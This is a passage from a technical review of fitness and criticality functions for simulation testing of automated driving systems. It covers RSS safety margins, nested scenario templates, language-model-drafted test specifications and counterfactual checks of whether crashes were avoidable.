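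RSS has separate formulas for distances along and across the lane, and a situation is dangerous only when both are too short. The Safety Force Field treats the two directions together. Nistér and colleagues argue that this allows a car to push diagonally into a slow, crowded lane when it cannot first get clear of the car behind in either direction. They prescribe no reaction times and leave each road user to allow for its own. To get a margin from this model, a tester has to add a response time and decide how to turn an overlap of volumes into a number.

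Hauer and colleagues also mention formalised traffic rules as a source of envelopes, such as those that Rizaldi and colleagues wrote in a theorem prover in 2017 and used to monitor vehicles.

### When another driver causes the violation

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 30 m/s on an open road and another car, also at 30 m/s, cuts in 40 m ahead. The margin immediately drops to −62.75 m. Under the template this counts as faulty behaviour, although the ego vehicle has not yet had time to react.

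RSS itself is more forgiving, because it also specifies how the rear car must respond when a gap becomes unsafe. The car must not accelerate beyond $a_{\text{accel}}$ during the response time, and afterwards it must brake by at least $a_{\text{min}}$ until the situation is safe again. A tester who takes only the distance formula from RSS leaves out this response rule. The problem doesn't arise in Hauer and colleagues' highway scenario, where the ego vehicle itself chooses to move in behind the other car.

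Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos (2020), in *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules*, tested against the whole rule. They wrote it in signal temporal logic, a language for requirements on values that change over time. A program can then calculate a robustness value for each run. The value is positive if the run satisfied the rule and negative if it didn't, and its size shows by how much. The margin is a simple case of a robustness value. They simulated 1,000 random ten-second runs on a three-lane highway with two other cars, and checked each run against RSS and against a rule with fixed minimum distances.

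| | Broke the fixed-distance rule | Kept the fixed-distance rule |
|---|---|---|
| Broke RSS | 210 | 19 |
| Kept RSS | 384 | 387 |

Hekmatnejad and colleagues consider the 384 runs meaningless as tests and the 19 worth a closer look. In 204 of the 229 runs that broke RSS, the largest shortfall was in the ego vehicle's response (its acceleration, braking or sideways speed), and in the other 25, it was in a distance. In one run that broke RSS, the car braked as soon as it detected the vehicle ahead, but it had accelerated too hard just before. A person watching the simulation would probably have marked the run as a pass.

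A drawback of robustness as a fitness function is that it compares distances in metres with accelerations in m/s². Unless the tester rescales them, a car that is 2 m too close and a car that brakes 2 m/s² too gently get the same score.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a conflict between pushing a system to its limits and not rejecting a good one. As test cases become more critical, they eventually reach a point where no safe way of driving exists. Hauer and colleagues' definition excludes such tests, since a correct system has to be able to stay inside the envelope, but their formula doesn't. A search that can place the other car anywhere will therefore favour the cut-ins that leave the smallest margin, even if no system could avoid leaving the envelope.

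### Choosing the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that an automated car usually responds faster than a human driver and can brake more effectively. If the response time is 0.5 s instead of 1 s, and the minimum braking is 6 m/s² instead of 4 m/s², the safe distance at 30 m/s falls from 102.75 m to 39.1 m. The 40 m gap that looked like a gross violation then passes with 0.9 m to spare, even though both cars are moving exactly as before.

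Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat this as a trade-off. If the formula allows for the front car braking extremely hard, the guarantee covers more cases, but the rear car has to drive as if the front car were already standing still, which at 30 m/s requires a gap of 159 m. They want regulators to set the values, possibly different ones for wet or icy roads.

The required gap depends heavily on road conditions. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) calculated it for two cars at 25 m/s under different braking assumptions. Intel, which then owned Mobileye, supported the analysis. The gap ranged from 1.4 m to 727 m. It was 40.5 m when both cars had good brakes and grip, and 695 m when the rear car was on ice. A bend reduces braking because steering uses some of the grip, and on a downhill slope gravity works against the brakes. A 5% downhill slope reduces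 both cars' braking by about 0.5 m/s², which alone turns the margin in the 10 m/s example from +1.25 m to −0.9 m.

Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula misses a case. If the rear car has better brakes, the two cars can touch while both are still braking, even though the rear car's calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. They added a second condition to cover this. The correction matters for Hekmatnejad and colleagues' experiment, which used a minimum braking of 4 m/s² for the ego vehicle and a maximum of 2.5 m/s² for the car ahead. With these values and both cars at 25 m/s, the original formula allows a gap of zero, and the corrected one requires 5 m. With the values in the table above, the required gap would be 78 m. Hekmatnejad and colleagues say that they chose their values for demonstration, but such lenient values may account for some of the 384 runs that satisfied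 RSS and broke the fixed-distance rule.

Koopman and colleagues' remedy is to divide the conditions a car may meet into small regions, such as flat dry road or icy hills, and calculate a separate safe distance for each. The formula then gives a guarantee within a region, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the car has recognised its region. This is easier in a simulator, where the tester sets the friction and slope and can enter them in the formula. The tester still has to assume how hard the front car can brake.

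In simulation, a tester can reveal the car's perception errors by calculating the margin from true positions. If the car measures a gap of 24 m that is really 22.5 m, it will calculate that it has kept to the 10 m/s envelope, while the tester will calculate a margin of −0.25 m. Testers who score recordings from real roads don't have this advantage, since their own measurements contain errors too.

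Standards leave most of the choice open. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that IEEE 2846-2022, a standard for the assumptions in such safety models, gives only a minimum set, which regulators or manufacturers are expected to refine. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) followed the standard and derived numerical bounds for four scenarios from real traffic data. *SafeCast* (2025), a method for predicting road users' movements, infers acceleration and braking limits from their past trajectories and uses different settings for highways and cities. Limits derived from recorded driving may be too low for a safety envelope, since drivers rarely brake as hard as they can in the recordings.

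Recent work also adjusts the envelope during the drive. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *VLM-CASE* that no single set of RSS parameters suits all conditions. In their system, a model that interprets camera images labels the road surface, weather and lighting every two seconds. A fixed mapping converts the labels into friction and visibility values, which set the limits on braking, steering and following distance. In the CARLA simulator, the resulting controller completed all its trials across several kinds of weather and road surface and did better than a conventional controller. These results concern driving rather than test scoring, but a test engineer could use the same mapping to give each simulated weather condition its own threshold.

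Some test generators use a single set of assumed values. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) uses a stopping distance based on braking at 6.5 m/s² plus a fixed 1.5 m, and describes both as heuristic values that come from no standard. A more careful option is to repeat the calculation with several values. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (Laughter, 2026) does this for a related measure, with three values each for reaction time, the front car's braking and the rear car's braking, or 27 settings in total. A tester who did the same for RSS could report which violations occur under every reasonable setting. Neither verdict in the table would hold under all of them, since the 24 m gap fails if the front car can brake at slightly more than 10 m/s².

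### The worst run the search has found

Hauer and colleagues consider a system safe if it stays inside the envelope in its worst run, but a search may miss that run. Hekmatnejad and colleagues explain why testing can never confirm that the worst run has been found. No general algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary system of this kind meets its specification, so repeated testing cannot determine the exact minimum margin over everything the system might do. A single negative margin proves a violation for the given parameters, but a positive minimum is only the smallest margin found so far.

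Proofs can fill part of this gap. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that a car obeying the RSS rule along its lane never collides with the car ahead, as long as the model's assumptions hold. It also generated monitors that check whether simulated cars agree with the model. The proof covers only the rule, so tests are still needed to check whether the car's software follows it.

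The formula gives the worst physical case in each of Koopman and colleagues' regions, such as a car with the weakest brakes following one with the strongest, so testers can run that case without searching for it. These cases don't cover faults unrelated to physics. A camera may miss a white lorry against a bright sky on a flat, dry road, where nothing unusual shows up in the formula.

### How long, and how bad

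Like minimum TTC, the minimum margin ignores how long the danger lasted. A counterpart to the exposure measures for TTC would add up the shortfall over time. A car that is 5 m too close for 0.2 s then scores at most 1 metre-second, and one that follows 4 m too close for 20 s scores 80. Hauer and colleagues chose the minimum because it marks the most dangerous moment, and it is enough for a yes-or-no verdict. But ranking tests by the minimum can mislead a search, because it rates the brief 5 m shortfall as worse than the 4 m shortfall that lasts 20 s.

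A bigger problem is that the margin does not reliably reflect severity. Suppose the ego vehicle fails to see a stationary car and hits it at 15 m/s without braking. At contact the gap is zero and the safe distance, with the values in the table, is 52.1 m, so the margin is −52.1 m. The car that follows 40 m behind another at 30 m/s scores −62.75 m without a collision. A search that minimises the margin would therefore rank the uneventful drive as more critical than the crash.

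Laughter measures severity separately from risk. For every moment in a recording, it assumes that the front car brakes immediately while the rear car keeps its current acceleration through the reaction time and then brakes. The smallest projected gap gives the risk, and the closing speed at contact gives the severity. Unlike RSS, Laughter uses the rear car's actual acceleration instead of the worst case.

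Laughter applied the measure to 745,540 recorded moments of car-following on one Chinese expressway. With a reaction time of 1 s and braking of 6 m/s² for both cars, the projection ended in a collision in 14.7% of them, at a median closing speed of 5.4 m/s. If this is typical, ordinary drivers leave such an envelope very often and rarely crash as a result. An automated car that never leaves it meets a stricter standard than the people around it, and a criticality function that reports every violation may overwhelm engineers with reports of ordinary driving.

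### Envelopes as search objectives

Hekmatnejad and colleagues also used the RSS rules to guide a search. When the search minimised RSS robustness, 58 of 350 runs (about 17%) broke RSS, compared with 23% under random sampling. When a search minimised the simpler fixed-distance score, 594 of 1,000 runs (about 59%) broke RSS. The RSS objective guided the search less well than the cruder score, so a better definition of safety may not produce a better search. They report only one search of each kind, however, so chance may have played a part.

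Newer test generators adapt the envelope to the task. *AuthSim* defines danger, boundary and safety distances around the ego vehicle and uses them as its criticality objective. If another vehicle is inside the danger distance, the ego vehicle will hit it even with full, immediate braking. Unlike a single margin, the three distances distinguish a car that has broken a rule but can still stop from one that can no longer avoid a crash by braking.

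Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ScenePilot*, object to RSS as a search objective because it is conservative by design. They consider this desirable on the road but counterproductive for finding critical tests, because a limit based on RSS would rule out many situations in which the car could still avoid a crash. They drop the response time and the acceleration from the formula and let both cars brake as hard as they physically can. Two cars with equal braking ability at the same speed then need no gap, so the car 40 m behind another at 30 m/s has a margin of +40 m. Their generator also accounts for room to steer, and trains the other vehicles to endanger the ego vehicle without making a crash physically unavoidable. It raised collision rates by 6.2 percentage points on SafeBench, a test suite for driving software. That result supports using the looser limit to guide the search, but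 the limit would be far too lenient as a pass mark, because a car that needs any time to react could pass and still hit the car ahead.

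## Requiring the intended manoeuvre before scoring danger

A small margin is evidence about lane changes only if the run contains a lane change. In the ten-parameter highway scenario, the ego vehicle should pull out from behind a slow car and move in behind a car in the middle lane (the lead car), while another car (the merging car) moves in behind the ego vehicle. For many parameter values, the ego vehicle instead pulls out in front of the lead car or not at all, or the merging car changes lanes several seconds too late. Some of these runs still have small margins, for instance because the ego vehicle follows the slow car too closely, and a search based only on margins may use up its allotted runs on them.

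Narrower parameter ranges don't solve this, because nobody knows before the run when the ego vehicle will change lanes. Hauer and colleagues therefore build the manoeuvre into the fitness function in the second half of their 2019 guideline. They call the presence of the manoeuvre a qualitative test goal and the margin a quantitative one. The fitness function penalises runs without the manoeuvre and counts the margin only in runs that include it.

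### Why the penalty has to shrink gradually

The simplest penalty gives every run without the manoeuvre the same bad score. Hauer and colleagues warn that the search then performs like random selection. If the manoeuvre occurs in one run out of a hundred, a first batch of 20 runs misses it about 82% of the time. All 20 runs then tie, like runs with an infinite TTC. With SimFusion's budget of 360 runs, random selection would find the manoeuvre three or four times on average.

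The templates instead use a penalty $m$ that measures how far the run was from the right form:

$$f = \begin{cases} m & \text{if the run lacks the right form} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A test case that comes slightly closer to the intended manoeuvre gets a slightly lower score, so the search can improve step by step before it finds a run that contains the manoeuvre. Every run that contains it scores 0, because an ego vehicle in the middle of a gap is no better for the test than one near its edge.

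A constant is good enough for common manoeuvres. Hauer and colleagues use one for the condition that the ego vehicle changes lanes at all, because many test cases in their highway scenario include a lane change.

### Templates for position and timing

The position templates look at a single moment, such as the instant when the ego vehicle crosses the lane marking. Let $s_e$ be its position along the road at that moment. If it should be between two cars at $s_1$ and $s_2$, the template is

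$$f = \begin{cases} \left|\dfrac{s_1+s_2}{2} - s_e\right| & \text{if the ego vehicle is not between them} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The penalty is 30 m when the two cars are at 100 m and 140 m and the ego vehicle is at 150 m. It falls to 25 m in a test case that puts the ego vehicle at 145 m, and it is 0 for any position inside the gap.

Hauer and colleagues measure the ego vehicle's distance to the middle of the gap so that one formula covers both ends. This can rank runs wrongly when gap size varies. An ego vehicle 10 m beyond a 40 m gap gets a penalty of 30 m, while one 20 m beyond a 10 m gap gets only 25 m, although it is twice as far from the gap. Measuring to the nearer car would avoid this.

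If the ego vehicle only has to be behind one car, at position $s_c$, the penalty is the distance by which it is ahead:

$$f = \begin{cases} s_e - s_c & \text{if } s_c < s_e \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Hauer and colleagues use this form in equation 8, where they apply the template to their highway example. The general template they print earlier, 2b, has its inequality reversed. It penalises an ego vehicle that is behind the other car, although they write that the penalty applies when the ego vehicle is ahead.

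Copying the printed template would steer the search towards runs in which the ego vehicle pulls out in front of the lead car, and those runs would look like serious violations. If the ego vehicle is 12 m ahead and both cars drive at 30 m/s, the distance to the lead car is −12 m. Subtracting the 102.75 m safe distance calculated in the earlier RSS example gives a margin of −114.75 m.

The timing template treats moments in the same way. If an event at $t_{\text{event}}$ should fall between $t_{\text{start}}$ and $t_{\text{end}}$, the template is

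$$f = \begin{cases} \left|\dfrac{(t_{\text{start}}-\Delta t_1)+(t_{\text{end}}+\Delta t_2)}{2} - t_{\text{event}}\right| & \text{if the event falls outside the window} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The allowances $\Delta t_1$ and $\Delta t_2$ widen the window at either end. In the highway example, the event is the merging car's lane change, and $\Delta t_1$ is 1 s so that the merging car may move slightly before the ego vehicle does.

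A tester can sometimes do without this template by having the simulator start the merging car's lane change when the ego vehicle crosses the marking, but this excludes runs in which the merging car moves first.

### Nesting the conditions

Hauer and colleagues combine the templates by nesting them. The function checks the conditions in a fixed order, and the first one that the run misses sets the score. Only a run that meets them all reaches the innermost level, the margin to the lead car. Each outer level also adds an offset, a large constant that keeps its scores above everything further in. With powers of ten as offsets, the function looks like this:

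| Condition, in the order of checking | Penalty if the run misses it | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| The ego vehicle changes lanes | a constant | 1,000,000 |
| It pulls out behind the lead car | metres by which it is ahead | 100,000 |
| The merging car moves in behind the ego vehicle | metres by which it is ahead | 10,000 |
| The two lane changes coincide | seconds between their midpoints | 1,000 |
| All conditions met | the margin replaces the penalty | none |

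The paper sets the constant in the top row to infinity, which makes its offset superfluous. Any finite constant works as well, and with a constant of 0, a run without a lane change scores 1,000,000. Five other runs come out as follows:

| Run | Score |
|---|---|
| Ego vehicle pulls out 12 m ahead of the lead car | 100,012 |
| Merging car is 30 m ahead of the ego vehicle | 10,030 |
| Lane changes are 2.5 s out of step | 1,002.5 |
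| Right form, 6 m margin | 6 |
| Right form, 3 m violation | −3 |

The 2.5 s could be the difference between the midpoints of the two lane changes. The ego vehicle crosses into the middle lane between 10 s and 13 s, and the allowance extends this window to 9 s to 13 s, with a midpoint of 11 s. The merging car crosses between 12 s and 15 s, with a midpoint of 13.5 s.

To count as simultaneous, the merging car must start no more than 1 s before the ego vehicle and finish no later than the ego vehicle does, so a merging car that takes over a second longer to cross can never meet the condition. The search would then get stuck just above 1,000, and the tester might conclude that the scenario has no dangerous test cases.

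Offsets have to be large because the levels mix metres, seconds and margins on one scale. If the offset for timing were 10 instead of 1,000, the run with lane changes 2.5 s out of step would score 12.5. A run of the right form with a comfortable margin of 40 m would score 40, so the search would discard it and keep the out-of-step run. This mistake does the most harm early in the search, since the first runs of the right form will often have comfortable margins.

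An offset must therefore exceed the highest score the next inner level can produce, including that level's own offset. In the highway example, an offset of 1,000 is enough. The lead car starts at most 300 m up the road and drives at up to 140 km/h, and the merging car begins its lane change no later than 13 s into the run. If the ego vehicle starts at 0 m, its margin when it pulls out stays below about 920 m. The same offset could fail if the lane change came a minute into the run, because an ego vehicle stuck at 80 km/h could by then be more than a kilometre behind the lead car.

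A search algorithm that only ranks runs needs no offsets if its software compares runs first by the level they reached and then by their value within that level.

### The version with several objectives

Nesting discards information. Suppose that in one run the ego vehicle pulls out 12 m ahead of the lead car, but the merging car behaves as intended. That run scores 100,012. In another run, the ego vehicle pulls out correctly, but the merging car is 30 m ahead of it and 2.5 s out of step. That run scores 10,030, so the search ranks it higher and may discard the first run, the only one in which the merging car behaved as intended.

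Hauer and colleagues therefore also give a version for Pareto search, which keeps a separate value for each template. The values for the ego vehicle's position, the merging car's position and the timing require only that the ego vehicle changes lanes, so the search can improve all three at once. If it does not change lanes, all three are set to a very bad value. The margin is infinite until every other value is 0. In the order of the table of conditions, the two runs now score $(0, 12, 0, 0, \infty)$ and $(0, 0, 30, 2.5, \infty)$. Neither dominates the other, so the search keeps both, and a genetic algorithm can combine the lead car's values from one with the merging car's values from the other.

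This advantage ends when the search finds its first run of the right form. That run has four zeros and a finite margin, so it dominates every run that misses a condition. Runs of the right form differ only in their margins, so the Pareto front shrinks to the run with the smallest margin.

### How far the evidence goes

The highway example is one of 24 scenario types into which Zhou and del Re sorted the highway crashes and near-crashes recorded in the SHRP 2 driving study. Hauer and colleagues report that they could write a suitable fitness function for each type with their templates, and they present the most complex one in full. They therefore argue that the templates are sufficient for most critical highway scenarios. Their supplementary material adds two experiments on the example, with videos of the worst cases that the single-objective and multi-objective searches found.

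This is good evidence that the templates can express a wide range of highway situations. The paper does not show whether they lead to better tests, because it does not compare them with random testing, with a function that lacks the conditions, or with functions that engineers wrote without templates. The 24 types also come from the crashes and near-crashes of human drivers, so they may leave out situations that people handle easily but an automated car does not.

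All 24 scenario types are on highways, and the templates rely on that. On a straight road every car has a position on the same axis, so checking whether one car is behind another takes a single subtraction, but cars on crossing roads have no such order. In 2021, Kolb and colleagues transferred the highway templates to intersection scenario types, added advice on avoiding pitfalls when applying search, and showed that the transferred templates can be applied.

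One way to make such a transfer is to compare times at the patch of road where the paths cross. In an unprotected left turn between two oncoming cars, the ego vehicle should enter the patch after the first car leaves it at, say, 6 s and before the second car arrives at 9 s. An ego vehicle that enters at 10 s is then 2.5 s from the middle of the window. A very cautious driving system might wait for both cars in every test case, however the search varied their speeds. The tester would then have no margin to report and would have to avoid recording the scenario as passed.

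### Dangers that nobody described

Conditions of this kind can hide the worst failures. In the highway example, an ego vehicle that fails to detect the slow car will drive into it without changing lanes, and the run gets the worst possible score because the first condition requires a lane change. An ego vehicle that pulls out 12 m ahead of a much faster lead car, which then hits it from behind, scores 100,012. Both crashes rank behind an uneventful lane change with a margin of 40 m, and a criticality function that uses only the fitness score will flag neither. These runs lack the required form because of faults in the driving system.

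Hauer and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, accepting that one could in theory drop the conditions and search a space of all possible scenarios for any violation of the safe envelope. They reject this because the space would have so many dimensions that current search techniques might fail. They also argue that people understand scenario types, so testing each type separately shows how well the system handles that situation, and they expect certification authorities to require such testing.

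The prediction about official tests is plausible, because Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, already tests emergency braking in named situations, seven of them car-to-car.

This reply justifies searching one scenario type at a time, but not ignoring a crash that turns up along the way. The tester has already run the simulation and has the full trace, so checking every run for collisions and envelope violations takes almost no extra computation. The conditions can guide the search while a criticality function without them determines which runs to report. The check still covers only the scenarios the search visits, which is one reason some researchers prefer searches that reward variety.

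Conditions can also reject good tests of the intended type. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, generated scenarios in which another car cuts in or brakes ahead of the ego vehicle. Their software accepts a scenario only if it satisfies every clause of a written specification, which covers the other car's manoeuvre and the ego vehicle's response. Separate judging code, which shares nothing with the specification, classed 284 of 400 attempts as valid. The specification had rejected 81 of these, but 203 of the 204 scenarios it accepted were valid. An engineer with plenty of computing time might accept losing those valid tests to get a list with almost no useless ones.

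### Whether software can now write these functions

Hauer and colleagues ended their paper by hoping for software that derives the fitness function from a description of the scenario. Such software now partly exists, but engineers still have to check its output.

A requirement already written in signal temporal logic can be scored automatically. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to search for inputs that minimise the formula's robustness value. For example, the requirement could be that if the ego vehicle pulls out behind the lead car, its margin stays positive. The robustness of an "if A, then B" requirement is the larger of the amount by which A fails and the amount by which B holds. The run with the ego vehicle 12 m ahead then scores 12, and the two runs with the intended manoeuvre score 6 and −3.

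No offsets are needed, and a score falls below zero only if the manoeuvre took place and the margin was negative. But runs of the right form no longer always rank first. One with a margin of 20 m scores 20 and ranks behind the run in which the ego vehicle pulled out 12 m ahead.

Researchers now use large language models to write fitness functions. *Search-Based Software Engineering and AI Foundation Models* (2025), a roadmap for the wider field, still treated this as an option to investigate. In driving research, *LD-Scene* (2025) uses a language model to write the function that steers its scenario generator, choose the weights and debug the code. People supply a template with example terms, such as one for collisions between vehicles, and the permitted range for each weight.

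*AED* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write reward functions for hostile cars around the ego vehicle. Reward functions serve as fitness functions in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error, but higher values are better. In the paper's left-lane-change example, the model wrote six candidates. Qiu and colleagues trained hostile cars on each, and a person chose the best function after watching videos of the resulting accidents. The chosen function first checks, much as the 2019 templates do, that the ego vehicle was changing lanes to the left before the collision. It also limits how sharply the hostile cars may steer and accelerate, and checks whether the ego vehicle was at fault.

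This condition alone did not reliably produce the intended accidents. In a highway setting with three hostile cars, 37% of the recorded runs ended in the intended left-lane-change accident and 62% in unintended accidents. Qiu and colleagues then trained a second reward function on examples of intended and unintended runs. With both functions, the share of intended accidents rose to 89%.

A hand-written reward function reached 58% in the same setting, compared with an average of 32% for the model-written function alone. In the other 17 highway settings, the model-written functions did better than the hand-written one, which was not aimed at any particular type of accident. On a roundabout, no method got above 25%.

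*AI-Based End-to-End Automotive Design and Software Development for SDVs* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses a language model to turn written requirements into emergency-braking simulations and pass-or-fail rules for each one, such as a minimum braking force or a final speed. These rules can serve as criticality functions but not as fitness functions. *Teach-to-Crash* cites the intersection templates, but uses language models to steer the search rather than to write a fitness function.

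Zeng and colleagues have gone furthest towards deriving the function from a description. A language model turns a plain-language description of the scenario into a draft specification in signal temporal logic, using a fixed library of quantities such as gaps, speeds and a simplified RSS margin. A checker then tests the draft against rules, for example that the dangerous manoeuvre must not already be present in the unedited traffic and that every speed or acceleration must be physically possible. The model gets up to three rounds to repair errors. The software uses the finished specification to derive both the objective that guides generation and the rule that accepts or rejects the result, so the two are always consistent.

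Zeng and colleagues tested this on the American road safety agency's list of 37 types of pre-crash situation. Public driving data could represent 16 of them, and the pipeline produced at least one valid scenario for 11. These 11 types account for 46.9% of all crashes.

The individual drafts were much less reliable. Across six language models and 14 types, 152 of 698 attempts gave a valid scenario, compared with 100 of 698 when the same models wrote the objective directly as program code. The formal language may not explain the higher success rate, because the comparison that Zeng and colleagues had planned in advance, on a smaller set of descriptions, showed an advantage of only 4 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to +14. The checker rejected 111 first drafts, which gave 3 valid scenarios when run unchecked and 15 after repair.

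Hand-written objectives are still hard to beat. When Zeng and colleagues tested 400 cut-in and braking cases, program code from a language model gave valid scenarios in at most 9% of attempts, while a hand-written weighted sum with tuned weights did so in 57%. Temporal logic specifications reached 71%, but the researchers had set the constants themselves during development. They did not test model-drafted specifications on the same cases.

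Their software also shapes the other car's path around a fixed path for the ego vehicle. When a real driving system controls the ego vehicle and brakes earlier or later, the intended manoeuvre may not occur. A tester would therefore still need conditions like those from 2019 to check the finished run.

In 408 of the 543 invalid attempts that reached generation, the conditions that the software could not satisfy included one about the road. Typically the draft required a crossing or turning car to be on the ego vehicle's road from the start, which is impossible for a car arriving from a side road. The checker passed these drafts, although an engineer reading them would probably have noticed the mistake.

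## Scoring a test by whether the collision could have been avoided

A run that contains the manoeuvre the tester wanted and ends in a crash is still a poor test if the ego vehicle could not have avoided the crash. Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 25 m/s and a car travelling at 15 m/s cuts in 5 m ahead of it. Even if the ego vehicle immediately brakes at 8 m/s², it needs a gap of 6.25 m to slow to the other car's speed, so it hits the car at a relative speed of about 4.5 m/s. If it has no room to steer either, no improvement to its software would have prevented the crash. A search for small distances, low TTC or negative margins will find many such runs if it can vary the gap.

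Some researchers argue that a function should favour crashes that the ego vehicle could have avoided, ideally ones it only just failed to avoid. Engineers can learn from these crashes because slightly earlier braking or different steering would have prevented them.

Few researchers built avoidability into their functions at first. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a review of work published between 2017 and August 2020, classifies studies in which the search controls another road user's whole path rather than a few parameters. It calls a study collision based if only a collision counts as a failure, and specification based if breaking a rule such as RSS counts. It separately records whether each study considers avoidability, and most did not. One collision-based study counted every collision, including some that turned out to be the pedestrian's fault. Another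 study allowed only rear-end collisions caused by the ego vehicle, so nobody had to determine blame.

The review rightly separates rule-breaking from avoidability. If another driver runs a red light three seconds before impact, the ego vehicle may have broken no rule but had plenty of time to brake. A specification-based function would pass that run, although most engineers would want to examine it.

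### A cost function for the boundary

One of the two studies that the review lists as considering avoidability is by Tuncali and Fainekos (2019), in *Rapidly-exploring Random Trees-based Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*. They look for runs on the boundary between crashing and not crashing, from either side. A run is interesting if a minor change would have prevented its collision, or would have turned its near miss into one. They ask three things of a good cost function, where a lower cost means a better test:

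- Of two similar collisions, the one with the lower relative speed should cost less, because a smaller change in the ego vehicle's speed would have prevented it.
- Of two similar collisions, the one with the smaller contact area should cost less, because a smaller change in steering would have prevented it.
- Without a collision, the cost should fall as the smallest TTC falls, and as the speed and contact area of the predicted collision fall.

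Their function is

$$R = (1 + s)\,(v^2 + \mathrm{TTC}_{\min}^2)$$

Here $s$ is the share of the vehicle's colliding side that the contact covers, from 0 to 1, and $v$ is the relative speed at impact. If the vehicles collide, $\mathrm{TTC}_{\min}$ is 0. Otherwise, $s$ and $v$ describe the collision that would have followed if both vehicles had kept their speed and direction from the moment of smallest TTC.

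| Run | $s$ | $v$ (m/s) | Smallest TTC (s) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips a quarter of the other car's rear | 0.25 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Hits the full width of its rear | 1 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Near miss, predicted full-width hit | 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Creeps up in a queue, 3 m gap | 1 | 1 | 3 | 20 |
| Hits the full width, faster | 1 | 4 | 0 | 32 |
| Hits a parked lorry without braking | 1 | 15 | 0 | 450 |

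OpenSBT's pedestrian example maximises the speed at the moment of closest approach, so its search looks for the most severe crash, whereas Tuncali and Fainekos look for the one that was easiest to prevent.

The formula satisfies all three requirements, but it treats one second of TTC as equal to 1 m/s of impact speed, so the harmless queue ranks ahead of a crash at 4 m/s. A tester could fix this by weighting the two terms.

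A more serious problem is that a low impact speed is only a proxy for avoidability. The lorry crash has the highest cost in the table, although the ego vehicle could have prevented it by braking at any point over the previous hundred metres. The cut-in 5 m ahead, which no amount of braking could have prevented, has a cost of only 40 because hard braking had already reduced the impact speed. A search with this function will therefore move away from failures in which the ego vehicle never detected the danger, which are the ones engineers most need to know about.

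The experiments in the paper test a search method more than the cost function. The search simulates short stretches of driving and saves the state at the end of each one. It then picks a saved state, gives the other cars new target paths and continues from there, favouring stretches that lower the cost or lead to unfamiliar situations. Tuncali and Fainekos compared it with their earlier method, which optimises a fixed set of path parameters. They ran each method 100 times in a scenario with three cars between the ego vehicle and the hostile car. The new method caused the ego vehicle to collide in 11 runs and the old one in 2. The old method usually got stuck when the hostile car hit one of the cars in between as it moved closer to the ego vehicle.

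The old method did better in an open three-lane scenario, with a mean cost of 12.5 against 17.7. Both methods minimised the same function, so the results don't show whether it finds more useful crashes than a simpler one. The ego vehicle used a deliberately simple controller, which Tuncali and Fainekos say is not comparable to a real driving system.

### Rewinding the run

A more direct way to find out whether a crash was avoidable is to simulate the moments before it again with the ego vehicle driving differently. In *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) rewind the simulation to two seconds before the collision, a figure they take from research on human reaction times, then change how the ego vehicle drives and run the simulation forward. The other vehicles follow the same driving rules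 as before, but they can react to what the ego vehicle now does instead of repeating their recorded movements.

Nishiyama and colleagues use two checks to decide whether a crash could have been avoided. In the first, an optimiser tries 100 combinations of three settings of the tested planner (the software that decides how the car moves). If one combination avoids the crash, engineers also learn which settings would have helped. If none does, the second check replaces the planner with a general collision-avoiding driver, which considers 30 random actions at each step and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. If the car still crashes, they call the crash unavoidable.

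This was applied to a planner at an intersection, where trained software drove the other cars. One set of 50 driving styles was varied, and the styles in another set were much more alike. Each row below covers 15,000 runs.

| Scene | Other drivers | Collisions | Avoidable with other settings | Avoidable only with the general driver | No escape found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car turns across | alike | 100 | 52 | 20 | 28 |
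| Oncoming car turns across | varied | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
| Car crosses from the side | alike | 23 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| Car crosses from the side | varied | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

The ego vehicle had no known way to avoid 134 of the 511 collisions (26%). In some of these, another car had left its course and driven straight at it. One avoidable crash exposed a weakness in the planner, which monitored too narrow an angle. The car ahead stopped in the middle of a turn, and the ego vehicle braked, then accelerated again and hit it.

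A verdict of "avoidable" is more reliable than one of "unavoidable", because an escape has been shown to work in simulation, while "unavoidable" means only that the two checks found none. But the escape may rely on hindsight. With 100 attempts at the same crash, one combination may succeed by making the ego vehicle arrive half a second later, which no driver would have had a reason to do.

The two-second window also has different effects at different speeds. Suppose a car drives at a constant speed $v$ into a stationary obstacle without braking. Rewinding by $T$ seconds puts it $vT$ metres from the obstacle. If the replacement driver takes $\rho$ seconds to react and then brakes at $a$, it stops in time when $v\rho + v^2/(2a) \le vT$, which gives

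$$v \le 2a\,(T - \rho)$$

In the experiment, the ego vehicle could brake at only 1 m/s² and the replacement driver acted immediately, so the limit was 4 m/s. The ego vehicle's top speed was 2 m/s, so braking could have prevented every crash of this kind. On a wet road with braking of 5 m/s², the limit is 20 m/s. If a car there hit a broken-down lorry at 25 m/s after having it in view for ten seconds, the crash would count as unavoidable unless the car could steer around the lorry.

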